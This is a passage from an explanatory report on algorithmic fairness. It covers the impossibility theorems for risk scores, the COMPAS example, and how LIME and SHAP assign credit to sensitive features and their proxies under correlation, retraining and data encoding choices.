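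Here a "positive" is a high-risk rating, so a false positive is bad for the person who gets it. Let $p$ be the share of a group that reoffends. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high risk. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. Northpointe's standard was equal PPV across groups, which is called predictive parity.

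Among $N$ people, $pN$ reoffend, and the tool correctly flags $(1-\text{FNR})\,pN$ of them. For every correct flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the $(1-p)N$ people who don't reoffend gives Chouldechova's identity:

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates $p$, their false positive rates must differ. The table gives these rates for a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2.

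| Out of 1,000 people | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and have a high-risk rating | 400 | 240 |
| Have a high-risk rating | 500 | 300 |
| Have a high-risk rating but do not reoffend | 100 | 60 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 8.6% |

In the Florida data that ProPublica used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With equal PPV and equal FNR, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate (FPR) 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended, and by the identity, a lower FNR raises the FPR. COMPAS doesn't take race as an input, so the gap arose without direct use of race.

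Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related theorem about scores that are probabilities in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). A model can meet three conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The first, calibration within groups, requires that 70% of the people in each group who get a score of 70% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. The second, balance for the positive class, requires that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups. The third, balance for the negative class, requires the same for people who don't have it.

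A few lines of algebra show why. Let $s_1$ be the average score of people in a group who have the outcome and $s_0$ the average score of those who don't. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

$$p=p\,s_1+(1-p)\,s_0,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad s_0=\frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-s_1).$$

Balance requires both groups to have the same $s_1$ and the same $s_0$. If $p$ differs between the groups, calibrated scores can meet this requirement only when $s_1=1$ and $s_0=0$, which is perfect prediction. For example, group A repays at 80% and group B at 60%. If good payers get an average score of 90% in both groups, calibrated scores for bad payers must average 40% in group A and 15% in group B.

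Meeting the conditions approximately does not help much either. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a model can nearly meet all three only if it is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

Both proofs use only the scores or ratings, the outcomes and the groups, not attributions. The rules in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem don't have access to group membership. The theorem applies equally to a model with a large attribution to race, a model with none, and a judge working without a model. A gap in false positive rates is therefore not evidence that a model used race, and removing race from the inputs may not close the gap.

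Equalising error rates may instead require using race. In the diabetes example, a single cutoff of 1.5% misses 1.7% of the white patients who have diabetes and less than 0.1% of the Asian patients who do. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that cutoffs of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would make both rates 0.7%. The clinic would again test some low-risk white patients and turn away some higher-risk Asian patients.

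*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) concludes from problems like this that error rates are poor evidence of discrimination. An error rate is an average over everyone with the same actual outcome, including people whose risk is far from the cutoff. If one group has more people at high risk, its error rates will usually differ from other groups' even when the model estimates everyone's risk correctly and applies the same cutoff to all. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality, and regard the impossibility theorems more as conflicts between flawed criteria than as limits on fairness itself.

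Philosophers disagree about which criterion, if any, captures fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness*, Brian Hedden argues that calibration within groups is the only statistical criterion that fairness requires, because without it the same score is different evidence for people in different groups. Lily Hu objects that a score calibrated for men and for women may still be miscalibrated for other groups to which the same people belong. Babic and Johnson King instead use the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a sign of whether a decision-maker cares equally about each group. In the table above, that ratio is one to one in both groups, so the tool would pass their test even though one group's false positive rate is more than double the other's.

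### When the same score means different things

So far the sensitive feature has affected how a decision-maker uses a prediction. It can also make the prediction itself more accurate, even when the groups don't differ in base rates or ability.

Suppose a college uses an entrance test to estimate applicants' ability and admits those with an estimate of at least 70. The test is accurate for group A but understates the ability of everyone in group B by 10 points, perhaps because fewer of them can afford coaching or a second attempt. A model that ignores group uses the raw scores. It rejects a B applicant who scores 65, although her ability is 75, and admits an A applicant whose score and ability are both 72. A model that adds 10 points for members of group B correctly admits both.

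If ability in each group follows a bell curve with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, the blind model admits 50% of group A but only 16% of group B. It rejects about two-thirds of the qualified applicants in group B. The model that adds 10 points admits 50% of each group and makes no mistakes.

If half the applicants are in group B, interventional SHAP attributes +5 points to the group feature for every member of B and −5 for every member of A in the accurate model. In the blind model, the attribution is zero for everyone. Someone who takes a high attribution as a sign of discrimination would flag the accurate model and pass the blind one, which turns away two-thirds of the able applicants in group B.

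The signs of the two values show that belonging to B instead of A raises the estimate, and the 10-point gap between the values is the size of the increase. If the model subtracted 10 points for group B instead, the signs would be reversed. A method that looks only at absolute values, or only at the sensitive feature's rank, can't distinguish a bonus from a penalty.

But the signs don't show whether the adjustment is right. If the test were accurate for both groups, adding 10 points would give group B an undeserved advantage. If the test understated group B's ability by 20 points, the same adjustment would correct only half the error. The SHAP values would still be +5 and −5 in both cases. An applicant from group A who sees −5 beside his group may also think the college deducted points from his score, when he is only below an average that includes group B's bonus.

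Psychologists call the general problem differential subgroup validity, meaning that an input predicts the outcome differently in different groups. Deck and colleagues mention hate speech as another example. Abusive language varies with the group it targets, so a detection system that accounts for the target can be more accurate and fairer.

COMPAS is a well-documented case involving gender. Corbett-Davies and Goel compared its scores, which did not use gender, with reoffending among defendants in Broward County, Florida. Fewer than 50% of the women with a score of seven reoffended, while more than 60% of the men did. Women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, and the two-point difference held across the range of scores. A judge who applied the same cutoff to everyone would therefore detain some women while releasing more dangerous men. For this reason,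 Wisconsin uses a separate tool for each gender. In such a tool, being a woman lowers the risk estimate, so gender would have a substantial attribution.

Ignoring race can cause the same sort of error in medicine. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues removed race from their diabetes model, it underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients. For example, the race-blind model gives a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5 a risk of 1.15%, which is below the cutoff, but close to 2% of Asian patients with that score have diabetes. Across the sample, the blind model would leave out nearly 14% of Asian patients who would benefit from a test, and would test about 9% of white patients for whom it isn't worthwhile.

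Corbett-Davies and Goel draw a general rule from such cases. A decision-maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using the sensitive feature if it helps, and then apply one cutoff to everyone. The cutoff depends on the decision's benefits and harms. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, for instance, a judge should detain people whose risk is at least 50%. If the sensitive feature adds no accuracy, the designer can safely leave it out.

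Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan reached a similar view of prediction in a 2018 paper, also called *Algorithmic Fairness*, but they give equity a larger role in the decision. They argue that even a decision-maker who cares about equity, such as a college, should predict everyone's performance as accurately as possible and then pursue equity in the decision, for example by setting different thresholds for different groups. In college admissions data, they found that including variables such as race in the prediction could improve both equity and efficiency.

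A high attribution to the sensitive feature can have two separate causes. The model may be correcting for an input that means different things in different groups, or the organisation may have decided to favour one group when setting the cutoff. People who accept the correction may still object to favouring a group, but an attribution for the final decision combines the two effects.

### Using the feature in training but not in prediction

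Some designers try to avoid using the sensitive feature directly by giving it to the training process but not to the finished model. The training process might, for example, penalise any correlation between gender and the model's predictions. Lipton and colleagues call these methods disparate learning processes. A model trained this way easily passes an attribution check because gender isn't among its inputs.

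Lipton and colleagues tested one such method on invented hiring data. Past employers had hired purely on experience, which averaged 5 years for women and 11 for men. The data also recorded hair length, which had no effect on hiring but was greater among women. The method almost equalised the hiring rates for men and women by favouring long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience lost their place because their hair was short, and some less experienced men with long hair gained one.

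Lipton and colleagues found the same pattern with more realistic inputs than hair length, using the records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers created a bias by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections. The inputs other than gender predicted gender only weakly, with an AUC of 0.59. Even so, the method tended to help applicants whose other details resembled those of a typical woman and to hurt those who resembled a typical man. Five of the 43 applicants it newly rejected were women.

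Using gender openly, by setting separate admission thresholds for men and women, worked better. Before any intervention, the admission rate for women was 71% of the rate for men. The method raised this to 78% at most. Separate thresholds raised it slightly more at the same accuracy, and could bring it to about 100% while reducing accuracy by less than one point. They also admit the strongest applicants within each group first, so they never reject a woman because she resembles a man.

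Lipton and colleagues' proof that thresholds are best assumes that the lender or college knows everyone's true probability of success, which nobody does when the data are poor. Their experiments still give a reason to be suspicious of a near-zero LIME or SHAP score for gender in a model designed to produce equal rates. If the rates are equal despite real differences in the inputs, another feature may be acting as a proxy for gender.

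### The case against direct use

One objection is that classifying people by race or gender is wrong whatever the results. On this view, a court should not detain a Black defendant because of what other Black defendants have done. A statistician could reply that every prediction relies on what other people have done, including people with the same debts or number of arrests. But race and gender are different because people generally can't change them, and governments have long used them to oppress people.

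Someone who holds this view would still object to the 10 points in the test example, and a high attribution would be relevant evidence. Deck and colleagues reply that whether a model uses sensitive features is only a narrow part of procedural fairness. They cite Leventhal's 1980 list of six components, which includes accuracy, consistency and the chance to have mistakes corrected. The blind college treats scores consistently, but it judges half of its applicants inaccurately.

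The law also limits direct use of sensitive features. US courts closely scrutinise any government use of race, even when it is meant to help, and in 2023 the Supreme Court largely barred race-conscious college admissions. A college that added the 10 points for a racial group would therefore probably be breaking the law, even if the adjustment were accurate. Courts have been more lenient about gender. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a sentencing tool to consider gender for accuracy, but did not decide whether this violated the constitutional right to equal protection.

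Another objection is that, even if accuracy matters, the data may not show which predictions are accurate. Suppose 40% of each group would commit another offence, but the police arrest 90% of the offenders in group B and only 60% of those in group A. The recorded rates would be 36% and 24%. A model trained on these records with group as its only input would predict exactly those rates. If the groups were the same size, SHAP would attribute +6 percentage points of risk to being in group B and −6 to being in group A. Test data from the same police force would not expose the error.

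In this case a high attribution for group does reveal an injustice, but it looks the same as the attribution in a model that corrects for a real difference, such as the one between men and women in Broward County. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) also gives arrest records as an example of data that may be rooted in past discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that there is no easy solution, because arrests and convictions are usually all that anyone can observe. They suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less affected by where and whom the police choose to patrol.

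Ceccon and colleagues' results suggest that removing group from the inputs would do little good if strong proxies remained. Biased arrests can even be a reason to include race. If the police arrest Black men for minor offences that they overlook in white men, three past arrests are weaker evidence of danger for a Black defendant than for a white one. A model with race as an input can adjust for this, but using race can do harm if the same policing also biases the outcome the model is trained to predict.

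Accurate base rates can also result from injustice. If group B repays less often because discrimination has left its members with lower wages and smaller savings, a lender that predicts this correctly will refuse more of them, making it harder for them to catch up. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that their single cutoff may be wrong here, and that a bank might improve the long-run distribution of wealth by setting different standards for different groups. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) goes further and argues for moving from formal to substantive fairness, which aims for equitable policy rather than matching statistics.

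This objection weakens the argument that an accurate model must be fair, but it doesn't support the view that a model is fair if it ignores the sensitive feature. Reuben Binns, whom Deck and colleagues cite, points out that if we treat people alike when they differ only in a sensitive feature, we assume that the other differences between groups come from personal choices. If those differences come from injustice instead, a model that ignores group membership leaves the effects of that injustice in place.

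### How people react when they learn the consequences

Surveys can help show whether most people object to direct use in itself or to its expected results. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 100 online workers about tools for predicting whether defendants would reoffend. 21% thought it fair to use race, but this rose to 42% if using race made the predictions more accurate. For gender, the figure rose from 26% to 55%.

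Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021) tested the same question with a randomised experiment in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*. They recruited 1,009 people, representative of the US population by sex, age and ethnicity, and described tools that help judges decide whom to release before trial. Participants chose between a tool that ignored race and one that used it, or made the same choice about gender. Among those who received no further information, 90% preferred the race-blind tool and 76% strongly preferred it. For gender, 65% preferred the blind tool. Many called the use of race immoral.

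Other participants first read a short passage in which experts argued that a blind tool could overestimate the risk posed by Black defendants or by women. These participants were significantly more supportive of using race or gender. Their average answer was close to zero on a scale from −3 (strongly prefer the blind tool) to 3 (strongly prefer the tool that uses race or gender), and the researchers could no longer detect an overall preference for the blind tool. They found effects of similar size among 209 computer scientists and 249 practising lawyers.

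A third set of participants saw how many defendants each tool would release. The blind tool always released half of each group, while the race-specific tool released between 30% and 70% of Black defendants. Support for the race-specific tool grew with the share of Black defendants it released. When that share was below 50%, participants answered almost exactly like people who had received no information. Nyarko and colleagues infer that people assume by default that using race would harm Black defendants.

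The experiment's expert passage gave only one side of the argument and stated that the blind tool "discriminates on the basis of race", so part of the effect may be ordinary persuasion. Support was lower among people who saw the release figures than among those who read the passage, even when the figures heavily favoured Black defendants. The figures also left out any effect on public safety. An average near zero could also reflect strong views on both sides rather than widespread indifference.

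A sizeable group also objected for reasons that did not depend on results. When participants had to choose between two reasons for blindness, most chose treating people as individuals, and only about 30% chose protecting Black defendants or women from worse outcomes. Yet even those who chose the first reason became more favourable to using race after reading that it could help Black defendants.

Nyarko and colleagues suggest that policymakers compare a model that includes the sensitive feature with one that leaves it out, and adopt the model that includes it only if it benefits the protected group. They recognise that relaxing the norm against using sensitive features could give people who want to discriminate an excuse to do so, so they propose leaving the feature out by default and requiring strong evidence for any exception. An attribution can't provide that evidence, because it describes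 one model and the decision depends on how two models affect the same people.

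## How do LIME and SHAP divide credit between a sensitive feature and its proxies?

The division of credit depends on which variant of SHAP the analyst runs and on how training happened to spread the model's reliance across correlated inputs. The earlier examples used interventional SHAP, which always gives zero to a feature the model ignores. Conditional SHAP can give the same feature a large score if it correlates with an input the model uses.

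### One model, two sets of scores

Suppose a lender scores applicants only on the length of their credit history, $x_1$, using the model $f=x_1$. The application form also asks for age, $x_2$, a sensitive feature for which credit history is a proxy. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is $\rho$.

With two features, each SHAP score again averages the effects of revealing the feature first and second. The average prediction is 0, so $v(\varnothing)=0$. Once the history is known, the prediction is $x_1$, whether or not age is known too. The two variants disagree only about $v(\{2\})$, the expected prediction when age alone is known. Interventional SHAP fills in the missing history from all applicants, which gives an average of 0. Conditional SHAP fills it in from applicants of the same age, whose histories average $\rho x_2$. The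 interventional scores are therefore

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(x_1-0)+\tfrac12(x_1-0)=x_1,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(x_1-x_1)=0,$$

and the conditional scores are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(x_1-0)+\tfrac12(x_1-\rho x_2)=x_1-\tfrac{\rho x_2}{2},\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(\rho x_2-0)+\tfrac12(x_1-x_1)=\tfrac{\rho x_2}{2}.$$

For an applicant who is one standard deviation above average on both history and age, with a correlation of $\rho=0.8$ between the two, interventional SHAP assigns 1 to history and 0 to age. Conditional SHAP assigns 0.6 to history and 0.4 to age, although the model never uses age.

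Conditional SHAP can give features nonzero scores even when the prediction is average. An applicant of the same age with an average history ($x_1=0$) gets an average prediction. Interventional SHAP gives both features zero, while conditional SHAP gives age +0.4 and history −0.4, because people of her age usually have longer histories than she does.

If $\rho=0$, the two variants agree. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) proves that they agree for any model with independent features, because knowing some features then gives no information about the rest. The choice of variant therefore matters only when features are dependent, as they must be for one to be a proxy for another.

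### Three models with almost the same predictions

Now suppose the correlation is 0.99. The lender could have trained a model that uses only age, or one that averages age and history, and predictions would barely change. Predictions from the history-only and age-only models typically differ by about 0.14 standard deviations. Here are the scores for the applicant with $x_1=x_2=1$.

| Model | Interventional SHAP: history / age | Conditional SHAP: history / age |
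|---|---|---|
| History only | 1 / 0 | 0.505 / 0.495 |
| Age only | 0 / 1 | 0.495 / 0.505 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 |

Interventional SHAP gives age 0%, 100% or 50% of the credit in models that make practically the same decisions. Conditional SHAP gives age about half the credit in every model, so its results can't be used to distinguish the model that uses age from the model that doesn't.

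In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues found the same pattern in census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The original and retrained networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. Interventional SHAP gave sex a score of zero in the retrained network, while conditional SHAP gave similar explanations for both.

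### True to the model or true to the data?

Frye and colleagues argue that conditional SHAP is right to treat such models alike, because two models that behave identically on real people have the same gender bias. Interventional SHAP distinguishes them only by testing combinations of inputs that don't occur, such as a 20-year-old with a 40-year credit history, and a model may behave erratically on cases unlike its training data.

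One experiment tested whether this matters, using generated data with a known right answer. Each case had 20 features that normally moved together, but in the outliers the first five broke the pattern. A model learned to identify the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation would give those five features the largest scores. Interventional SHAP didn't do this for a quarter of the outliers when the data had little noise, and for two-thirds when the data had more. Conditional SHAP made far fewer mistakes.

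That is strong evidence against interventional SHAP for models that detect broken correlations. But it can matter which of two similar models a lender uses. When the correlation is 0.8 instead of 0.99, many people have a history that doesn't match their age. A 60-year-old who recently moved to the country gets a low score from the history-only model and a high one from the age-only model. And anyone who objects to direct use of age will object only to the age-only model, however similar the two models' decisions are.

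*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on the purpose. Interventional scores are "true to the model" because they describe what the model computes, while conditional scores are "true to the data" because they reflect how the inputs are related in the population.

They support this with two experiments. In the first, they trained a model to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, then replaced up to ten of the top-ranked features with their average values. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking, because changing a feature that the model ignores has no effect on the prediction. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained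 a model to predict it. The conditional ranking found more of the 40, because the model had picked some genes and dropped others that carried much the same information, and conditional SHAP gave the dropped ones some of the credit.

Conditional SHAP can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use, which may be useful to an auditor looking for proxies. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index (BMI). Conditional SHAP still gave BMI a substantial score because it correlates with the model's inputs. The researchers suggest the same method could expose a model that depends on a sensitive feature its designers excluded, though they add that a simple correlation analysis could also find the proxies.

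Their suggestion works on the earlier postcode example, where interventional SHAP gives group zero although the lender approves 90% of group A and 10% of group B. For a model that uses a single proxy and ignores group, the conditional score for group is

$$\phi_{\text{group}}=\tfrac12\big(E[f\mid \text{group}]-E[f]\big),$$

half the distance between the group's average prediction and everyone's. That comes to +20 points for members of A and −20 for members of B.

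But the formula doesn't account for why the proxy predicts repayment. If the lender used steady income instead, and it was equally associated with group, the scores would again be +20 and −20. The perfect predictor from the previous section would get +5 and −5, even though it satisfies equalized odds. In these simple cases, the conditional score is half the gap in approval rates, so a compliance officer could get the same information by calculating the gap directly.

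The conditional score for group also becomes harder to interpret when there are more proxies. Suppose an application contains nine inputs that each reveal group perfectly, and the model uses one of them. In each ordering, the first of these ten features (the nine proxies and group itself) gets all the credit, because the other nine add no information. Each comes first in a tenth of the orderings, so group gets 10% of the credit. With a single perfect proxy it would get 50%, even though the decisions and the gap between the groups would be the same. Redundant encoding can therefore shrink the conditional score for group as well as hide group from interventional SHAP.

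A third approach accounts for which features cause changes in others. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) defines $v(S)$ as the expected prediction if someone set the features in $S$ to the applicant's values, so that anything they cause changes too. In the credit history example, being older gives people time to build a longer history, so age gets $\rho x_2/2$, the same as in conditional SHAP. If age and the proxy were correlated only because a third factor affected both, age would get zero, as in interventional SHAP. This approach is closer to what many people mean by indirect use, but it requires knowing the causes. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), that knowledge is missing in the vast majority of applications.

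In practice, the version of SHAP often depends on the software. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) notes that the usual SHAP package fills in missing features the interventional way by default. Conditional SHAP is harder to compute because few applicants share exactly the same values, so the analyst has to estimate what the missing ones would have been. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* lists path-dependent TreeSHAP, a version for decision trees, among the conditional methods, but when Frye and colleagues tested Tree SHAP, its scores roughly tracked the interventional ones. A compliance officer who receives a chart labelled "SHAP" may have to ask which variant produced it.

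### What LIME does with correlated columns

LIME's usual settings for tabular data also ignore correlation. LIME draws each column of its altered copies separately, so a copy can combine any age with any length of history. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how LIME also divides each numerical column into quarters and records only which quarter a value falls in. The coefficient for history then compares copies whose history falls in the applicant's quarter with all other copies.

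The applicant with $x_1=x_2=1$ is in the top quarter for both age and history. Histories in that quarter average 1.27, and the rest average −0.42. For the history-only model, LIME therefore gives history a score of about 1.7, the difference between the two averages. It gives age zero, apart from random variation, because age and history are unrelated in the copies. The 1.7 isn't comparable with SHAP's score of 1 for history, but SHAP also gives age zero. Both methods would give age all of the credit in the age-only model and half of it in the averaging model.

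LIME relies on unrealistic cases for this result. With a correlation of 0.8, fewer than one in 600 real applicants are in the top quarter for credit history and the bottom quarter for age, compared with one in 16 of LIME's copies before weighting. Part of LIME's explanation may therefore describe how the model treats people who don't exist, which is the same objection Frye and colleagues raise to interventional SHAP.

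As people usually run them, LIME and SHAP describe the model rather than the population, but many researchers use them to draw conclusions about the population. Ragodos and colleagues examined 150 business papers that used LIME or SHAP and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data. In their simulations with a known linear relationship, the scores often failed to match even the direction of a feature's true effect. One reason is that even a feature that always helps gets a negative SHAP score for anyone who has less of it than average. Correlated features made the mismatch worse. A low LIME or SHAP score for age is therefore poor evidence that age has little to do with who gets a loan.

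### When a zero score does show independence

In one situation, a zero score really does guarantee equal treatment of groups. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, proved this for a linear model whose features are all independent of one another, and Ferrara, who worked on that paper, includes the proof in his 2026 thesis. Write $Z$ for the sensitive feature, which is one of the inputs, and $\phi(X)$ for the whole set of SHAP values. The theorem says that three statements are equivalent:

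$$\phi_Z=0\ \text{for everyone}\iff f(X)\perp Z\iff \phi(X)\perp Z,$$

where $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of". The second statement is demographic parity for the score. The third is a stricter condition that some direct tests of fairness use.

By the earlier formula for linear models, the SHAP value of the sensitive feature is $\beta_Z(z-E[Z])$, where $\beta_Z$ is its coefficient. People differ in $Z$, so the value can be zero for everyone only if $\beta_Z=0$. The prediction then depends only on the other features, which are independent of $Z$, so the prediction is too. If $\beta_Z$ isn't zero, the prediction changes with $Z$ and the other features don't offset the change.

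Jain and colleagues' claim that negligible SHAP values are equivalent to demographic parity therefore holds in this special case when the values are exactly zero. But the theorem assumes that no feature is related to any other, which means the sensitive feature has no proxies. Hardly any real dataset meets that condition, and if one did, deleting the sensitive feature would be enough to achieve demographic parity.

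Without independence, the equivalence fails for both variants of SHAP. Mougan and colleagues give an example in which $x_1$ is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability and the sensitive feature is its square, $x_2=x_1^2$, so one group has $x_2=1$ and the other has $x_2=4$. The model uses only $x_1$, so interventional SHAP gives the sensitive feature zero. Conditional SHAP gives it half the difference between the group's average prediction and the overall average, which is also zero because positive and negative values cancel in each group.

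The predictions still depend on group, because one group's scores are more spread out. If the score is $x_1$ itself and a lender approves everyone above 1.5, it approves half of the group with $x_2=4$ and nobody in the other. Something similar could happen if two groups had the same average income but one had more rich and more poor members. An analyst could detect this dependence by applying conditional SHAP to the approvals instead of the scores, which would give $x_2$ a credit of +12.5 percentage points in the group with approvals and −12.5 in the other. Interventional SHAP would still give $x_2$ zero.

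### How retraining can reverse the ranking

When several models make almost the same predictions, which one a lender ends up with depends partly on the training method. The lasso, a form of linear regression that pushes coefficients to exactly zero, tends to keep one of a group of correlated features and drop the others. The elastic net, a related method, spreads the weight among them. When Chen and colleagues used the elastic net on their gene data, the interventional ranking also spread credit among correlated genes.

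How credit is divided also depends on chance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) studies what happens when someone retrains a model on the same data with a different random seed. It focuses on gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the remaining errors. If the first tree happens to use history, it leaves less for age to explain, and later trees keep favouring history. At a correlation of 0.9, trees used the first-chosen feature 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as its correlated partners, depending on tree depth. The paper's simplest formula had predicted a ratio of 5.3. Random forests build their trees independently, so credit is divided more evenly.

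Caraker and colleagues proved that no ranking of correlated features can have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful, meaning that it puts features in the order of the model's own scores.
- It is stable, meaning that the same ranking applies to every retrained model.
- It is complete, meaning that it ranks one feature of every pair above the other, without ties.

The proof assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, the first scores higher in one possible model and the second scores higher in another. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say history above age, and a stable ranking keeps that order for every model. But age scores higher in some model, so the ranking is unfaithful to that model. Caraker and colleagues verified the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

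An auditor might examine a single trained model to check whether a proxy for a protected group outranks a legitimate feature. If the two features are strongly correlated and about equally important on average across retrained models, the answer is close to a coin flip, so two auditors who examined separately trained models would disagree about half the time.

The order of two features varies most across retrained models when the features are about equally important on average. Caraker and colleagues estimate the share of models with the less common order as $\Phi(-|\mu|/\sigma)$, where $\mu$ is the average difference between the two features' importance across retrained models, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

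| Average difference in importance | Models with the less common order | Chance that two audits disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| $0.5\sigma$ | 31% | 43% |
| $1\sigma$ | 16% | 27% |
| $2\sigma$ | 2% | 4% |

The paper's theorem on audits also covers differences too small for a significance test on one model to detect. By its formula, some of these differences are large enough to make the odds far from even.

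It is unclear how different two features have to be for their ranking to be stable. In one of the paper's simulations, with a correlation of 0.9 and effects of 1.1 and 0.9, the ranking never flipped. In another, with the same correlation and difference in effects, it flipped 48% of the time. A survey of 77 public datasets found unstable rankings in 68% of them, so the problem is common, but that figure doesn't measure how often a sensitive feature or a strong proxy is involved.

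The theorem also applies to conditional SHAP if the two features have equal effects and the same place in the causal structure, but the ranking matters less there. In the table of three models, conditional SHAP ranks history first for one model and age first for another, though the scores are 0.505 and 0.495, which someone reading them would call a tie. The danger of being misled by a ranking is greatest with interventional SHAP and with procedures such as LimeOut that judge a model by which features make a top-ten list.

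Caraker and colleagues propose averaging SHAP values over retrained models, a method they call DASH. The analyst trains the model at least 25 times with different seeds, takes the average absolute SHAP value of each feature in each model, and averages these across the models. The analyst then reports features that can't be separated as tied. In simulations with correlations between 0.5 and 0.9, this reduced ranking reversals from 16–19% to 3–4%. Close pairs need more models. For two tumour measurements in a breast cancer dataset, the order still reversed about 30% of the time with 25 models, and it took 50 to stop this.

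Averaging explanations across retrained models shows what the lender's training procedure tends to produce, which helps a developer check whether the data and method encourage reliance on a proxy. Ragodos and colleagues also found that averaging over accurate models brought explanations closer to the true relationships in the data. But a refused applicant was assessed by only one model, and the average may not describe it. If half of the retrained models use only age and half use only history, the average gives each feature about half of the credit, whichever model the lender deployed. The interventional score for the deployed model is more relevant to whether it uses a feature directly, even if that score would be unstable under retraining.

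The seed changes how much the model relies on a feature, and SHAP may report that reliance correctly each time. Caraker and colleagues therefore seem wrong to conclude, in an example about ZIP codes, that the audit result depends on the seed and not on the model's actual reliance. Two auditors who examine the same model with the same settings should get nearly the same answer, but they can't infer from it whether the lender's next model, trained on the same records, will use age.

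### Binning age and recoding race

Routine choices in data preparation also shift credit between features. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) used census records of 46,144 people in Virginia to predict whether each earned more than $50,000. They grouped age into ranges, as analysts often do, and retrained the model for each number of ranges.

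When age was divided into fewer ranges, it had lower SHAP values and ranked lower. For some people, its rank changed by as much as 20 places. Where age had been the most important feature, it often dropped three to five places. Some age ranges were affected much more than others.

These scores may be accurate. A model given only an age range, such as 30 to 45, has less information about age, so it may actually depend on age less. But it can recover some of that information from correlated inputs, and interventional SHAP then credits those inputs instead of age. Two lenders with the same customers could get quite different scores for age because only one grouped it by decade, and the scores wouldn't show which lender's decisions were worse for older applicants.

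Race involves more arbitrary choices, since analysts often merge small categories. Hwang and colleagues compared a version with four categories (White, Black, Asian and Other) with versions that separated one category from everyone else. The average SHAP value of race fell in every case. When they separated White people from everyone else, the average fell slightly, but race was the top feature for far fewer people. This change would be hard to see in a summary chart, even though it would affect many individual explanations.

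The split also depends on how many columns a feature takes up. Software often stores a category as several yes-or-no columns, so gender may become one column for "woman" and another for "man". In the first section's example, the lender's model takes 5 points off for being a woman, and 40% of applicants are women. If the model instead takes 2.5 points off for "woman" and adds 2.5 for "man", the gap between women and men is still 5 points. But each woman's gender score of −3 is now split into two scores of −1.5, and either could drop out of a list of top features. Hwang and colleagues add up the columns' scores to avoid this.

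The choice of reference point can have a larger effect. Some versions of SHAP compare each person with a single fixed case instead of the average over many people, and a common choice is a case in which every input is zero. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* gives the example of a model that lowers its prediction by 10 for men. With the all-zero case as the reference, a man's gender gets a score of zero if the analyst codes men as 0 and −10 if the analyst codes men as 1, although the model treats him the same either way.

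## On real data, do the attributions match the measured gaps between groups?

On census data, LIME and SHAP attributions usually match the direction of the gap between groups, but their size is a poor guide to the size of the gap. SHAP scores for sex and race correspond more closely to how much the gap shrinks when the developer removes that feature and retrains the model.

### Income predictions in three census datasets

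Papanikou and colleagues trained random forests, models that average many decision trees, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They used a standard benchmark from the 1994 US census (48,842 people) and 2023 data for California (203,278 people) and Louisiana (20,970 people). For each model, they measured how much more often it predicted a high income for men than for women.

They then used LIME and SHAP to explain 100 high-income predictions for each sex (50 in Louisiana). They averaged the attribution of sex separately for men and women and took the difference. They did the same for race, comparing White and Black people. Finally, they retrained each model without the sensitive feature and measured the gap again.

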